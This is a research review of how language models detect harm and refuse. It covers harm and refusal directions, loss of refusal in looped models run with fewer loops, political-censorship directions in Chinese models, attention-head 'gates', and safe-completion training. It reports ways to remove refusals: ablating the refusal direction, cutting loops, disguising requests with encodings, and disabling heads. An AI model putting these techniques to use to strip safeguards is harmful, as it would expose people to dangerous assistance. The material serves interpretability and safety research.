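There is good evidence that the harm direction does more than promote refusal words. If that were all it did, adding it to the cake prompt would have made "No" more likely, but the model answered "Certainly". The same direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests. Its effect therefore depends on what the prompt asks for, as one would expect if it changed how the model represents the request.

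The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because the bomb prompt shows that this direction promotes "No" even when "No" is the wrong answer. The researchers take the unchanged "No" on the cake prompt as a sign that the model still represents the request as harmless, but that prompt would probably get a "No" under refusal steering whatever the model represented about harm. The result does show that adding the refusal direction doesn't make the model report harm, so the two directions have different effects. Neutral answer words, such as "A" and "B", would give a cleaner test of whether the representation of harm stays the same.

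A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the plotted "refusal rate" in this experiment was the share of "No" answers. A model that says "No" here has answered the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. The commenter thought this might undermine the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal" is mainly a functional name. They thought the direction promotes words that carry the meaning of refusal, and that the context determines which words. They accepted that this may be shallower than declining to answer. Asked what would happen if the prompt did not specify the two answers, they said the model might sometimes decline and sometimes still answer something like "No".

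If they are right, the refusal direction has more to do with execution than with a decision to decline. In that case, the experiment separates detection from what follows it, but doesn't show whether what follows is one stage or two.

Two further results from the study support the separation between recognising harm and refusing. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on how they represented harm, so the researchers propose using that representation as a detector, called Latent Guard. Harm directions also varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. Later work has built on this separation, including *HARC* (2026), which fine-tunes models to couple the two directions more tightly.

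### Refusal in looped models

Azizi and colleagues approach the same split by cutting a model's computation short, in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. The looped models they studied feed the output of one block of layers back into the same block:

h′ = f(h, x)

Here x is the input, h is the state before a loop, and h′ is the state after it. Every loop uses the same weights, so whoever runs the model can choose how many loops to run, and fewer loops require less computation. The main experiments used three versions of Ouro, a family of models trained with four loops. Two of these versions, labelled "Thinking", had extra training in reasoning.

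The researchers gave each model 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and used a separate safety model to label the replies. They measured refusal by the refusal gap, which is the share of harmful prompts the model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses all prompts or none of them scores 0.

For detection, they trained a new probe after each loop and measured how far its AUC rose above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the AUC was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. Dividing 0.467 by 0.486 gives the share of detection that it kept, 0.961. Its refusal gap fell from 0.827 to 0.133. The other two models showed smaller losses of refusal:

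| Share kept with one loop | Harm detection | Maths accuracy | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.954 | 0.553 | 0.359 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.961 | 0.398 | 0.161 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.985 | 0.646 | 0.555 |

Refusal fell much further than detection in all three models. It also fell further than accuracy on school maths problems, but that difference was clearly larger than sampling error only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

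The loss is large even at settings someone might choose to save money. With two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89 percent of its maths accuracy but helped with 20.5 percent of harmful requests instead of 3.8 percent. Jailbreaks also became more effective with fewer loops. Under one common type, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking helped with 71.7 percent of harmful requests at full depth and 83.0 percent with one loop.

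A model with too few loops may write nonsense, which a safety model may label as harmful help, so Azizi and colleagues discarded repetitive replies before calculating these rates. With one loop, this left Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with replies to only 98 of the 260 harmful prompts and 75 of the 200 harmless ones. For Ouro-2.6B-Thinking with one loop, 96 percent of replies to harmful prompts passed the filter, and the rate of harmful help still rose from 3.5 to 34.4 percent.

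In another check, which required no generated text, the researchers compared the probabilities of a sentence that begins to comply and a fixed refusal. At full depth, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence the higher probability for 40.5 percent of harmful prompts and 76.0 percent of harmless ones. With one loop, the figures were 77.0 and 78.0 percent, so by this measure the model hardly distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Ouro-1.4B also showed this effect, but Ouro-2.6B-Thinking did not.

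Ordinary models lost their abilities in the opposite order, maths before refusal. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 62.5 percent of its maths accuracy and 89.4 percent of its refusal gap. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with two loops kept 89 percent of its maths accuracy and 78 percent of its refusal gap. A general loss of ability would not easily explain both results. However, these are two different models, and only 35 percent of the cut-down Qwen model's replies to harmful prompts passed the filter.

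### What do the missing loops add?

After each loop, the researchers also computed a difference-of-means refusal direction from the prompts the model refused and those it accepted. After one loop, this direction's cosine similarity with the full-depth direction was only 0.41 in Ouro-1.4B and 0.49 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, compared with 0.84 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which also kept the most refusal. Azizi and colleagues conclude that information about harm is present early, while the direction that turns it into refusal takes more loops to stabilise.

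Ablating the full-depth direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 95 to 13 percent in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98 to 75 percent in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95 to 89 percent in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The paper treats these results as evidence that refusal depends on one direction. That seems right for Ouro-1.4B, but the Thinking models could evidently refuse most harmful prompts without it.

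Adding the direction back with one loop gave similarly uneven results. Before steering, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking refused 32 percent of harmful prompts and 49 percent of harmless ones in this test. Steering raised these rates to 91 and 69 percent. The refusal gap rose from −0.17 to +0.22, while a random direction of the same length raised it only to −0.05. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, so the vector itself carries no information about which prompts are harmful. The improvement suggests that the rest of the computation could already use some information about harm after one loop. But in the other two models, steering increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts and barely changed the gap.

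### Would one signal with two thresholds look the same?

A single harm signal could explain the refusal gap if it must be stronger to trigger refusal than for the probe to detect it. The separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts are harder to explain this way. If running fewer loops only weakened the signal, the model should refuse fewer prompts of both kinds. With one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking did refuse fewer harmful prompts, but its refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 4.6 to 17.3 percent.

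The signal may have become noisier instead of weaker. Noise would push some harmless prompts above the refusal threshold and some harmful ones below it. But it should also lower the probe's AUC, because the signal would separate harmful from harmless prompts less well.

With one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking refused 30.6 percent of harmful prompts and 17.3 percent of harmless ones. If it refused whenever a prompt's signal was above a threshold, 69.4 percent of harmful prompts were below that threshold and 17.3 percent of harmless prompts were above it. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the chance that the harmful one was below the threshold and the harmless one above it would then be 0.694 × 0.173, or 0.12. The harmless prompt has the higher signal in those pairs. The AUC is the chance that the harmful prompt has the higher signal, so it could not exceed 0.88 under this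 rule, but the probe's AUC was 0.967.

The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Model and loops | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Highest AUC with one threshold | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, 1 | 66.4% | 40.0% | 0.866 | 0.960 |
| Ouro-1.4B, 4 | 88.7% | 15.0% | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 1 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 0.880 | 0.967 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 4 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 0.994 | 0.986 |
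| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 1 | 59.6% | 13.3% | 0.946 | 0.982 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 4 | 88.5% | 5.0% | 0.994 | 0.989 |

At full depth, refusal could be a simple threshold on the signal the probe reads, but with one loop it could not be in any of the three models. The test is less decisive at two loops, where the limit for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking is 0.982 and the probe's AUC is 0.987, a difference well within the error. The refusal rates and AUCs also come from overlapping but different sets of prompts, so small differences in the table mean little.

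This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show what refusal depends on. Refusal may depend on a different signal that takes more loops to form. Or it may depend on the same signal, with later computation garbling the result when there are too few loops. In that case, something after detection has failed, but not necessarily a dedicated refusal mechanism.

The researchers fitted a new probe after each loop, so the probes can find harm information wherever it lies, while the machinery that produces refusals may respond only to a particular direction. When Azizi and colleagues scored one-loop states along the full-depth refusal direction, the AUC in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking was 0.887, close to the limit of 0.880. So the probe may be detecting harm information that the model can't yet use to refuse.

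The probe may partly be detecting particular words rather than harm. Maruyama and Pace, in *harmfulness directions in olmo*, measured harm directions at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. The AUC was already about 0.9 near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing. After they had a language model reword the test prompts to remove shared vocabulary, early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the harm directions seem to have relied heavily on specific words.

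Azizi and colleagues reduced this problem by including harmful and harmless prompts on matching topics, but some of the harmful prompts had no harmless counterpart. They also found that with only a quarter of Qwen3-1.7B's layers, a probe reached an AUC of 0.878 but the model solved none of the maths problems. An AUC of 0.96 after one loop therefore doesn't show that the model has finished computing whether a request is harmful.

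### Training refusal at every depth

Before any retraining, the researchers tried to fix the problem by adjusting how many loops the model ran on each prompt. Ouro has a built-in rule for stopping early, but with this rule it ran almost the same number of loops on harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers also ran a simulation in which prompts were already labelled as harmful or harmless, with one loop count for each group. This did little better than using the same count for every prompt.

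Changing the training worked better. They fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B on 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, along with 1,200 ordinary instructions and maths problems. Standard training applies the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, to the model's output after its final loop. In the alternative, they chose a loop at random for each example and applied the loss there. With one loop, the resulting models behaved as follows:

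| Training | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 66.4% | 40.0% | 0.264 |
| Final loop | 98.3% | 86.5% | 0.118 |
| Random loop | 98.4% | 58.5% | 0.399 |

After standard training, the one-loop model was safe mainly because it refused nearly everything. Training at random depths made its refusals more selective, although it still refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Over three training runs, the one-loop gap averaged 0.430 with random depths and 0.066 with the final loop only. In the main run, training at random depths did not change full-depth maths accuracy.

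The benefit was less clear in Huginn-0125, a looped model of a different design that its developers trained with 32 loops on average. After standard safety training, it helped with 19.4 percent of harmful requests at four loops, compared with 3.1 percent at 32. Training at random depths kept that rate at or below 4.0 percent at every depth tested. But from four loops upwards, it also made the model's refusals slightly less selective than standard training did, with a refusal gap of 0.379 against 0.453 at four loops.

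These results fit the idea that training can make a model refuse in response to a harm signal that already exists at each depth. But retraining might also have strengthened the harm signal in the early loops, and refusal rates can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Is a harm signal enough to cause refusal?

Zhao and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding a harm direction. COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, probes could distinguish harmful from harmless content with 91 percent accuracy by layer 7 of 24, but the model did not settle on refusing until around layer 20.

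The researchers then looked for individual features with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. They found features that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing these features eliminated refusal, but adding them to harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strength, so they were necessary for refusal but not sufficient.

The two studies may agree better than they seem to, because one added a difference-of-means direction and the other added a few features. The direction contains everything that differs on average between harmful and harmless prompts, while the features contain only part of it. If refusal requires both a threat and a demand for money, adding only a threat feature to a birthday message won't cause refusal, but adding the average difference between blackmail and birthday messages supplies both signals.

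The starting prompts matter too. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the harm direction turned answers into refusals in Sarvam-30B, but the requests were already harmful, so any other signals required for refusal were probably present. Sarvam-30B is also a mixture-of-experts model, so the architecture is less likely to explain the negative result in gpt-oss-20b. Mixture-of-experts models can contain experts that specialise in detecting harmful content, such as the group identified in *SAFEx*.

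Adding a single feature can be enough to make a model refuse a harmless request that is already close to the point of refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes experiments on Gemma-2-2b-it with three such prompts. The researchers measured the refusal signal as the strength of the refusal direction at layer 15. They then calculated which changes at layer 5 would increase it most, and looked for sparse autoencoder features that pointed in the same direction as those changes. When they added a feature for infectious disease to a prompt about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, the model refused, citing a "potentially dangerous pathogen". A feature for sexual content had a similar effect on a prompt about hugging someone.

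The Gemma researchers chose features that they expected to increase the refusal signal, whereas COAI Research describes its gpt-oss-20b features as responding only to harmful prompts. A feature can respond reliably to harm and still have little influence on refusal by itself. Distance from the border is probably not the whole explanation, because a strong enough push should then have worked in gpt-oss-20b. But stronger pushes do not always help. In Gemma, the effect on the refusal signal peaked near the features' normal maximum strength and then declined.

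Results from GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model in the same family, also suggest that the choice between a direction and individual features matters. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* found separate harm and refusal vectors in that model, and steering along the harm vector shifted its behaviour smoothly. The obvious next experiment is to add both a harm direction and individual harm features to the same harmless prompts in the same model. It should use the normal chat template throughout, because COAI Research found that the template made steering much less effective.

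The necessity result also casts some doubt on the idea that models refuse without recognising harm. In gpt-oss-20b, refusal disappeared when the harm features were removed, so the model apparently had no other route to refusing those prompts. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that models refused some harmless prompts whose activations lay nearer to the harmless group. A suspicious word in such a prompt may activate a few harm features, enough to trigger refusal but too few to move the whole activation into the harmful group. The model would then have detected something it treats as harm, but the comparison with group averages would have missed it.

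## Is there a separate step at which the model decides to refuse?

Between recognising harm and refusing, a model may go through a separate step that selects a response based on what it has detected. Alternatively, the harm signal might feed straight into the components that write refusals, and "decision" would then just be a name for how strong the signal has to be to trigger a refusal. Of the three proposed stages, the decision stage has the weakest evidence. Researchers can train a probe to measure detection and count refusal phrases to measure execution, but they have no agreed measure of a decision. They infer a decision when models detect the same thing but respond differently, or when changing a component changes the response.

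### One topic, four kinds of response

The behavioural case comes mainly from political censorship. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank collected 32 replies to sensitive questions in Chinese from each of four open models. Human reviewers sorted them into categories, and one reply could fall into several:

| Model | Developer | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
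| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Probes could identify political sensitivity in all four models, even on topics left out of the probes' training. Detecting a sensitive topic therefore doesn't determine how a model responds to it.

This comparison doesn't show that any of these models has a separate step for choosing a response, because they were trained on different text, and a model trained mostly on official accounts of an event may repeat them without such a step. Differences within one model are more informative. GLM-Z1-9B, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong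 Kong. Its English answers show that it had learned the facts, so the language of the question must have changed how it used them. Censored Chinese web text could explain some slanted answers in Chinese, but it is a less likely source of the refusals, since web pages rarely contain any.

The models also differ in what makes them refuse. Some of the Chinese models refused even a plain question about what happened at Tiananmen Square. Microsoft's model refused only provocatively worded prompts, such as one calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. Both kinds of model detect the topic, but Microsoft's refusals depend on the tone instead.

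### Removing the political direction

Frank then tried to change the responses by removing a "political direction", the difference between the mean activations for sensitive prompts and for matched prompts on other subjects. Frank concludes that this ended censorship in four models, and that GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini then answered accurately. The replies that human reviewers coded for those three models changed only a little:

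| Type of reply | Before | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% |
| Evasive | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| Confabulated (invented or confused) | 15.6% | 12.5% |

Each column covers 32 replies, so the number of accurate ones rose from 15 to 17. These models had refused only two to five of 48 prompts, so there was little censorship to remove, and removing the direction eliminated those refusals. As a control, Frank also removed directions for sentiment and formality, as well as random ones. Removing one of these control directions shifted Phi-4-mini's refusal rate by 8.3 points, more than its starting rate of 6.3 percent. With so few refusals, it is hard to tell a specific effect from noise.

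The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, refused more often and was the one that confused Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Of 96 replies after the intervention, only 1 percent were accurate, while 39 percent described the wrong event, 20 percent gave a wrong date, 14 percent went off topic and 19 percent were garbled.

The direction seems to carry facts as well as policy in this model, but the strength of the intervention may also have contributed to these errors. Frank used

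h′ = h − α(v̂·h) v̂

where v̂ is the political direction scaled to length 1. With α = 1 this is ordinary ablation. In Qwen3-8B, however, most refusals survived at α = 2 and disappeared only at α = 8. At that strength, an activation with a value of 1 along the direction ends up at −7, so the intervention pushes the model hard the other way. Strength is probably not the whole explanation, since the same kind of intervention on a direction for ordinary harmful requests produced no wrong events.

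Even a cleaner result would not have isolated a separate decision step, because the political direction separates sensitive prompts from ordinary ones and is therefore a detection direction. If removing it stops censorship, then censorship depends on detection, but that would also be true in a model with a single signal and no separate decision.

### Does each laboratory build its own link?

If models decide what to do about political topics and harmful requests in the same way, they might use some of the same internal machinery for both. Frank measured the cosine similarity between the political direction and a safety direction computed from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The similarity was close to 0 in models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and 01.AI. In Zhipu's GLM-4, it was 0.93 at layer 6 and fell to about 0 in the late layers.

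The apparent difference between laboratories depends on the prompts used. When Frank recomputed GLM-4's political direction from a broader set of questions, its cosine with the safety direction at layer 6 was only 0.16, with a margin of error that included 0. The number of prompts also matters. In Yi-1.5-9B, from 01.AI, the cosine was 0.83 when the safety direction was computed from eight pairs of prompts and 0.06 when it was computed from 120.

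A near-zero cosine between two directions doesn't rule out a shared decision step, since a later component can read both. Frank reports that removing the safety direction in Qwen3-8B also removed political censorship, even though the cosine between the safety and censorship directions was about 0.05. But of the model's 48 replies after this intervention, 35 percent were still refusals and 23 percent were evasive. It remains unclear whether the model handles the two kinds of content together.

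Frank also inserted Qwen3-8B's political direction into GLM-4, where refusals went from five of 48 to four, and concludes that each model learns its own routing. The result is weak evidence about routing in particular, because there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates for anything. A direction for detection would probably fail to transfer too.

Yi-1.5-9B, Frank's main example of detection without routing, did refuse 6.2 percent of the political questions in Chinese. One could amplify the political direction to test whether the model's political signal is too weak to trigger refusals in English. Refusals at moderate strength would show that the signal was already linked to refusal but too weak. If the model kept answering at strengths that cause refusals in other models, the link is probably missing.

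*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* gives more direct evidence that post-training creates a new mechanism for refusing. It follows OLMo-3 7B through its training. The part of the model's activations that represents moral content had nearly reached its final pretrained form by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning then changed it moderately (a cosine of 0.757 between before and after). The direction that separates refused from answered requests changed much more, with a cosine of only 0.155 between the base model's version and the chat model's.

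Removing the refusal direction from the OLMo chat model reduced refusals from 25 percent to 0 and lowered its accuracy on moral judgements only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73. OLMo can therefore judge that something is wrong without refusing. Moral judgement and refusal were harder to separate in Llama-3.1 8B, where the same kind of intervention lowered accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60. Neither result shows whether the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse or only helps produce the refusal text.

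### When refusals give way to slanted answers

Most of the research on decisions asks only whether a model refused. In Alibaba's Qwen family, this would have missed an important change. Frank asked four models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, score how closely each answer followed the Chinese government's line, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda):

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant of answers |
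|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The newest models no longer refused, but their answers had the highest possible slant, so a benchmark that only counts refusals would miss this censorship. The rise in slant is less striking than the disappearance of refusals, because the oldest model already scored 4.33 for slant. The scores may also be too high. In another set of replies, Gemini labelled 43 as evasive in the style of Chinese censorship, but a human reviewer agreed on only 14. The judge also flagged two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as similar to refusals because they were short, scripted statements.

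One model can also respond differently to different sensitive topics. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank gave Qwen3-8B eight questions in each of 15 political categories. The model refused all eight about Tiananmen and only one of the other 112. A panel of three judge models rated half of its answers about Tibet as slanted and half as factual, and rated all eight about Hong Kong as factual.

Frank then added the political direction at increasing strength. Refusals reached 75 percent in the categories for Xinjiang and internal party politics, but in those for Hong Kong and Falun Gong the judges found slanted answers instead of refusals. This is hard to explain with a single sensitivity signal that triggers refusal at a fixed level, since the same intervention led to different responses. But each category had only eight prompts, and Frank checked the judges' labels against human labels only on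 whether a response was a refusal.

If models have a decision step, it has to choose among several responses. It may also need information that a measure of harm or sensitivity leaves out, such as the language or the exact topic.

### Training a model to answer in part

OpenAI has trained models to do more than answer or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which the company used for GPT-5, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They wanted to fix a weakness in o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. When they asked o3 for technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance, it answered in full, but it refused when they asked for the same information in a way that sounded slightly more suspicious. Its response depended on the apparent intent of the request, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

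Safe-completion training teaches three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly. For requests that are acceptable only up to a point, it gives general information without usable detail. If it cannot safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. The model first learns these from examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply with

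r = h × s

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives as well as doing what the user asked. Here are some invented scores for replies to a question about a dangerous chemical:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
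| General explanation without usable detail | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The reward depends on what the reply contains, so it does not favor an outright refusal when a safe partial answer would be more useful.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one with safe completion and one with refusal training. Outside reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent. GPT-5 also gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, but those two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

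A single harm signal with two thresholds could produce three kinds of response without a separate decision mechanism. The model would answer below the first threshold, answer partially between the two and refuse above the second. OpenAI's policy is a little harder to fit into that scheme, because it tells the model to refuse a user who states an intention to cause harm, even if the information requested is general enough to give to anyone else. The model therefore has to consider both the user's intent and the danger of the information, though it might combine them into one score. Yuan and colleagues studied only the replies, so their results can't show how the model chooses.

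### A gate and its amplifiers

The search for a decision inside models has mostly dealt with the simpler choice between refusing and not refusing. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank looked for attention heads that connect the detection of a sensitive or harmful topic to refusal. The prompts came in pairs, such as a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and one about the Berlin Wall in 1989. Frank combined four methods:

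1. Logit attribution measures how strongly each head pushes directly towards refusal words and away from the first word of a normal answer.
2. A directional intervention weakens the part of a head's activation that lies along the detection direction. Frank then checks whether the model becomes more likely to answer the sensitive question as it would answer the matched one.
3. Interchange swaps a head's activation between the two prompts in a pair.
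4. Knockout disables a head and measures whether later heads push less towards refusal.

The methods ranked the heads differently. Of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads, those that push hardest towards refusal words are in the last layers. Head 17 in layer 17 ranked 292nd by that measure in the main test, and sixth in the directional intervention. But among the ten heads that Frank tested with interchange, it had the strongest combined effect in the two directions of copying. Frank calls it a gate, meaning a component that starts the push towards refusal, and uses "amplifiers" for later heads that strengthen the push.

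Interchange swaps an activation between two runs and gives two percentages, necessity and sufficiency. Suppose the model's loss on a normal answer about the Berlin Wall is 1.0 after the Berlin Wall question and 3.0 after the Tiananmen question, a gap of 2.0. A higher loss means the model assigns the text a lower probability. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the gate's activation from the Berlin Wall run replaces the one in the Tiananmen run. In Qwen3-8B it was 1.13 percent, which would lower the loss from 3.0 to about 2.98. Sufficiency is the share of the gap that appears when the Tiananmen activation replaces the Berlin Wall one. It was 0.34 percent, which would raise the loss from 1.0 to about 1.007.

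Frank found similar arrangements in two other models:

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that weakened after knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | layer 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | layer 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | layer 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effects in Qwen3-8B are tiny but unlikely to be due to chance. When Frank randomly flipped the signs of the results for each prompt pair 10,000 times, none of the ten heads reached the gate's combined score. The gate may still not be the most important head in the model, because Frank didn't test the other 1,142 heads with interchange.

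The knockout results are less clear. In a check on 20 prompt pairs, disabling the gate in Qwen3-8B reduced the later heads' push towards refusal by 10.5 percent. Disabling random heads at similar depths reduced it by 3.9 percent on average and by 7.7 percent at most, so part of the effect may come from removing any head at all. In each of the three models, one later head pushed more strongly towards refusal after the knockout. In Phi-4-mini, this was the head Frank describes as the top amplifier. A simple chain in which the gate switches on the amplifiers would not predict this increase, though other components may have compensated for the missing gate.

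The gate's attention pattern makes it a plausible link between detection and refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the gate attends mainly to the sensitive word on sensitive questions and to punctuation on matched questions. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position. However, the gate might just be the last part of detection, picking out the sensitive word and passing it on, and the amplifiers might be part of execution. Showing that the gate makes a decision would require evidence that changing it changes the response while later layers still represent the topic as sensitive. Frank's knockout test measured only the push towards refusal.

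### Does the gate change what the model writes?

Frank also disabled heads in Phi-4-mini while it replied to harmful requests. Two people who did not know which heads were disabled labelled 33 replies per condition as refusals or not, and agreed on 194 of the 198:

| Heads disabled | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate | 32 of 33 |
| 5 heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| 7 heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
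| 10 heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| 26 heads across several layers | 14 of 33 |

Refusal hardly depends on the gate. Refusals fell sharply only when Frank disabled heads in several layers at once, so if there is a decision, many heads probably contribute to it. The experiment did not include a control that disabled ten random heads, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from general damage to the model. In Gemma-2-2B, disabling all the groups of heads that Frank had identified reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29.

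Another test suggests that Phi-4-mini's gate can trigger refusals even though the model can also refuse without it. When Frank disguised 120 harmful requests with an encoding, the model refused none of them. Inserting the gate's activation from the plain version of each request restored 58 refusals, by an automatic count. Redundant routes to refusal would produce this pattern. The same experiment restored no refusals in Qwen3-8B, but the automatic count had found only nine refusals of the plain requests in that model, so there were few to restore.

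A single gate may matter even less in larger models. Frank compared four pairs of smaller and larger models from the same generation, and in every pair the directional intervention on the most influential head had a smaller effect in the larger model. The effect fell from 0.906 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.016 in Qwen2.5-72B (in units of loss per token).

### Evidence against a compact decision

Other studies also find that many components contribute to refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that the top attention head in OLMo-3 accounts for 11.7 percent of the attention heads' total contribution to the refusal signal. The top ten heads account for 45 percent, and the top 67 account for 80 percent. MLPs supply 38 percent of everything written to the signal at the point where the model starts its reply.

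Attention and MLPs may contribute to refusal in different ways. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compares the output of each component with the refusal direction. The MLPs pushed towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts. Several attention heads pushed towards refusal on harmful prompts, but had no effect or pushed away from it on harmless ones. On this interpretation, the model always has some tendency to refuse, and attention determines whether it does. The decision would then come from the combined effect of many components, not from any single one.

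An editing study seems to be evidence against a decision in the middle layers, where Frank found the gates. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, wanted to make models refuse harmful requests more often by changing only a small share of their weights. To choose the weights in Llama-3.1 8B, they scored each of the 4,096 numbers that the MLP in almost every layer adds to the residual stream, and kept the top 20 percent. Most of these were in layers 1 to 6 and in the last layer, with few in between.

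The method could easily have missed a decision in the middle. It scored only MLP outputs, so it could not have found an attention head like Frank's gate. It also compared two runs on the same harmful request, one followed by the opening words of a refusal and the other by the opening words of a helpful answer, so the choice had already been made in both. Such a comparison should mainly find components that respond to those opening words, probably in early layers, and components that continue them, in late layers.

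The selected weights are not the only ones that affect refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues raised the refusal rate for requests about crime from 42.2 to 83.6 percent by editing the selected weights, but editing the weights with the lowest scores instead still raised it to 65.0 percent.

Researchers can also look for the decision as a direction in activation space rather than as a set of components. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that the decision can be read from the activations of Qwen models but is spread over many directions. In one small model from another family, a single direction captured it almost fully.

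### Is there a point of no return?

Even if many components contribute to refusal, the model could still decide to refuse at a definite depth. The best evidence for this comes from Llama-3.1 8B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* describes swapping activations between 36 pairs of similar requests that differed in harmfulness. At layer 16, patching in harmful content strengthened the refusal signal, but replacing harmful content with harmless content did not reliably weaken it. Before layer 15, the same replacement did weaken it. Llama seems to decide to refuse by about that depth, after which the decision no longer depends on the evidence that led to it. OLMo-3 showed no such asymmetry, so this may not be a general feature of refusal.

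A decision to refuse at one layer might still not be final, because the model runs again for every token it writes. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan added a harm direction at layer 10 during a single run. Refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by layer 18. When they added the direction again for each new token, the model recovered about 65 percent of its refusals. They conclude that the decision forms over the course of the reply. But repeating the intervention also makes it stronger overall, so the refusals may have returned because of the added strength rather than because the decision takes several tokens to form.

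## How is the refusal put into words?

However a model arrives at a refusal, it has to make words such as "I cannot" more likely than words such as "Here is". This stage, execution, is the easiest of the three to measure because a model's output is a list of scores for words. Weng and colleagues used those scores to follow refusals through the layers and find which updates make them more likely.

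### Scoring an update by the words it favours

Weng and colleagues start with two short word lists. The refusal list contains "I", "Sorry", "cannot", "can't", "unable", "apologize" and "won't", and the compliance list contains "Sure", "Here", "First", "To", "Step" and "Let's". For a state h of the residual stream, they use the logit lens to get a logit for each word. The refusal evidence score is then

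RES(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

where z_r stands for the logits of the refusal words and z_c for those of the compliance words. This equals the logarithm of the refusal words' total probability divided by the compliance words' total probability. A score of 0 means that the two lists are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

The refusal writing score of an attention or MLP update is the change it makes to that evidence:

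RWS = RES(state after the update) − RES(state before it)

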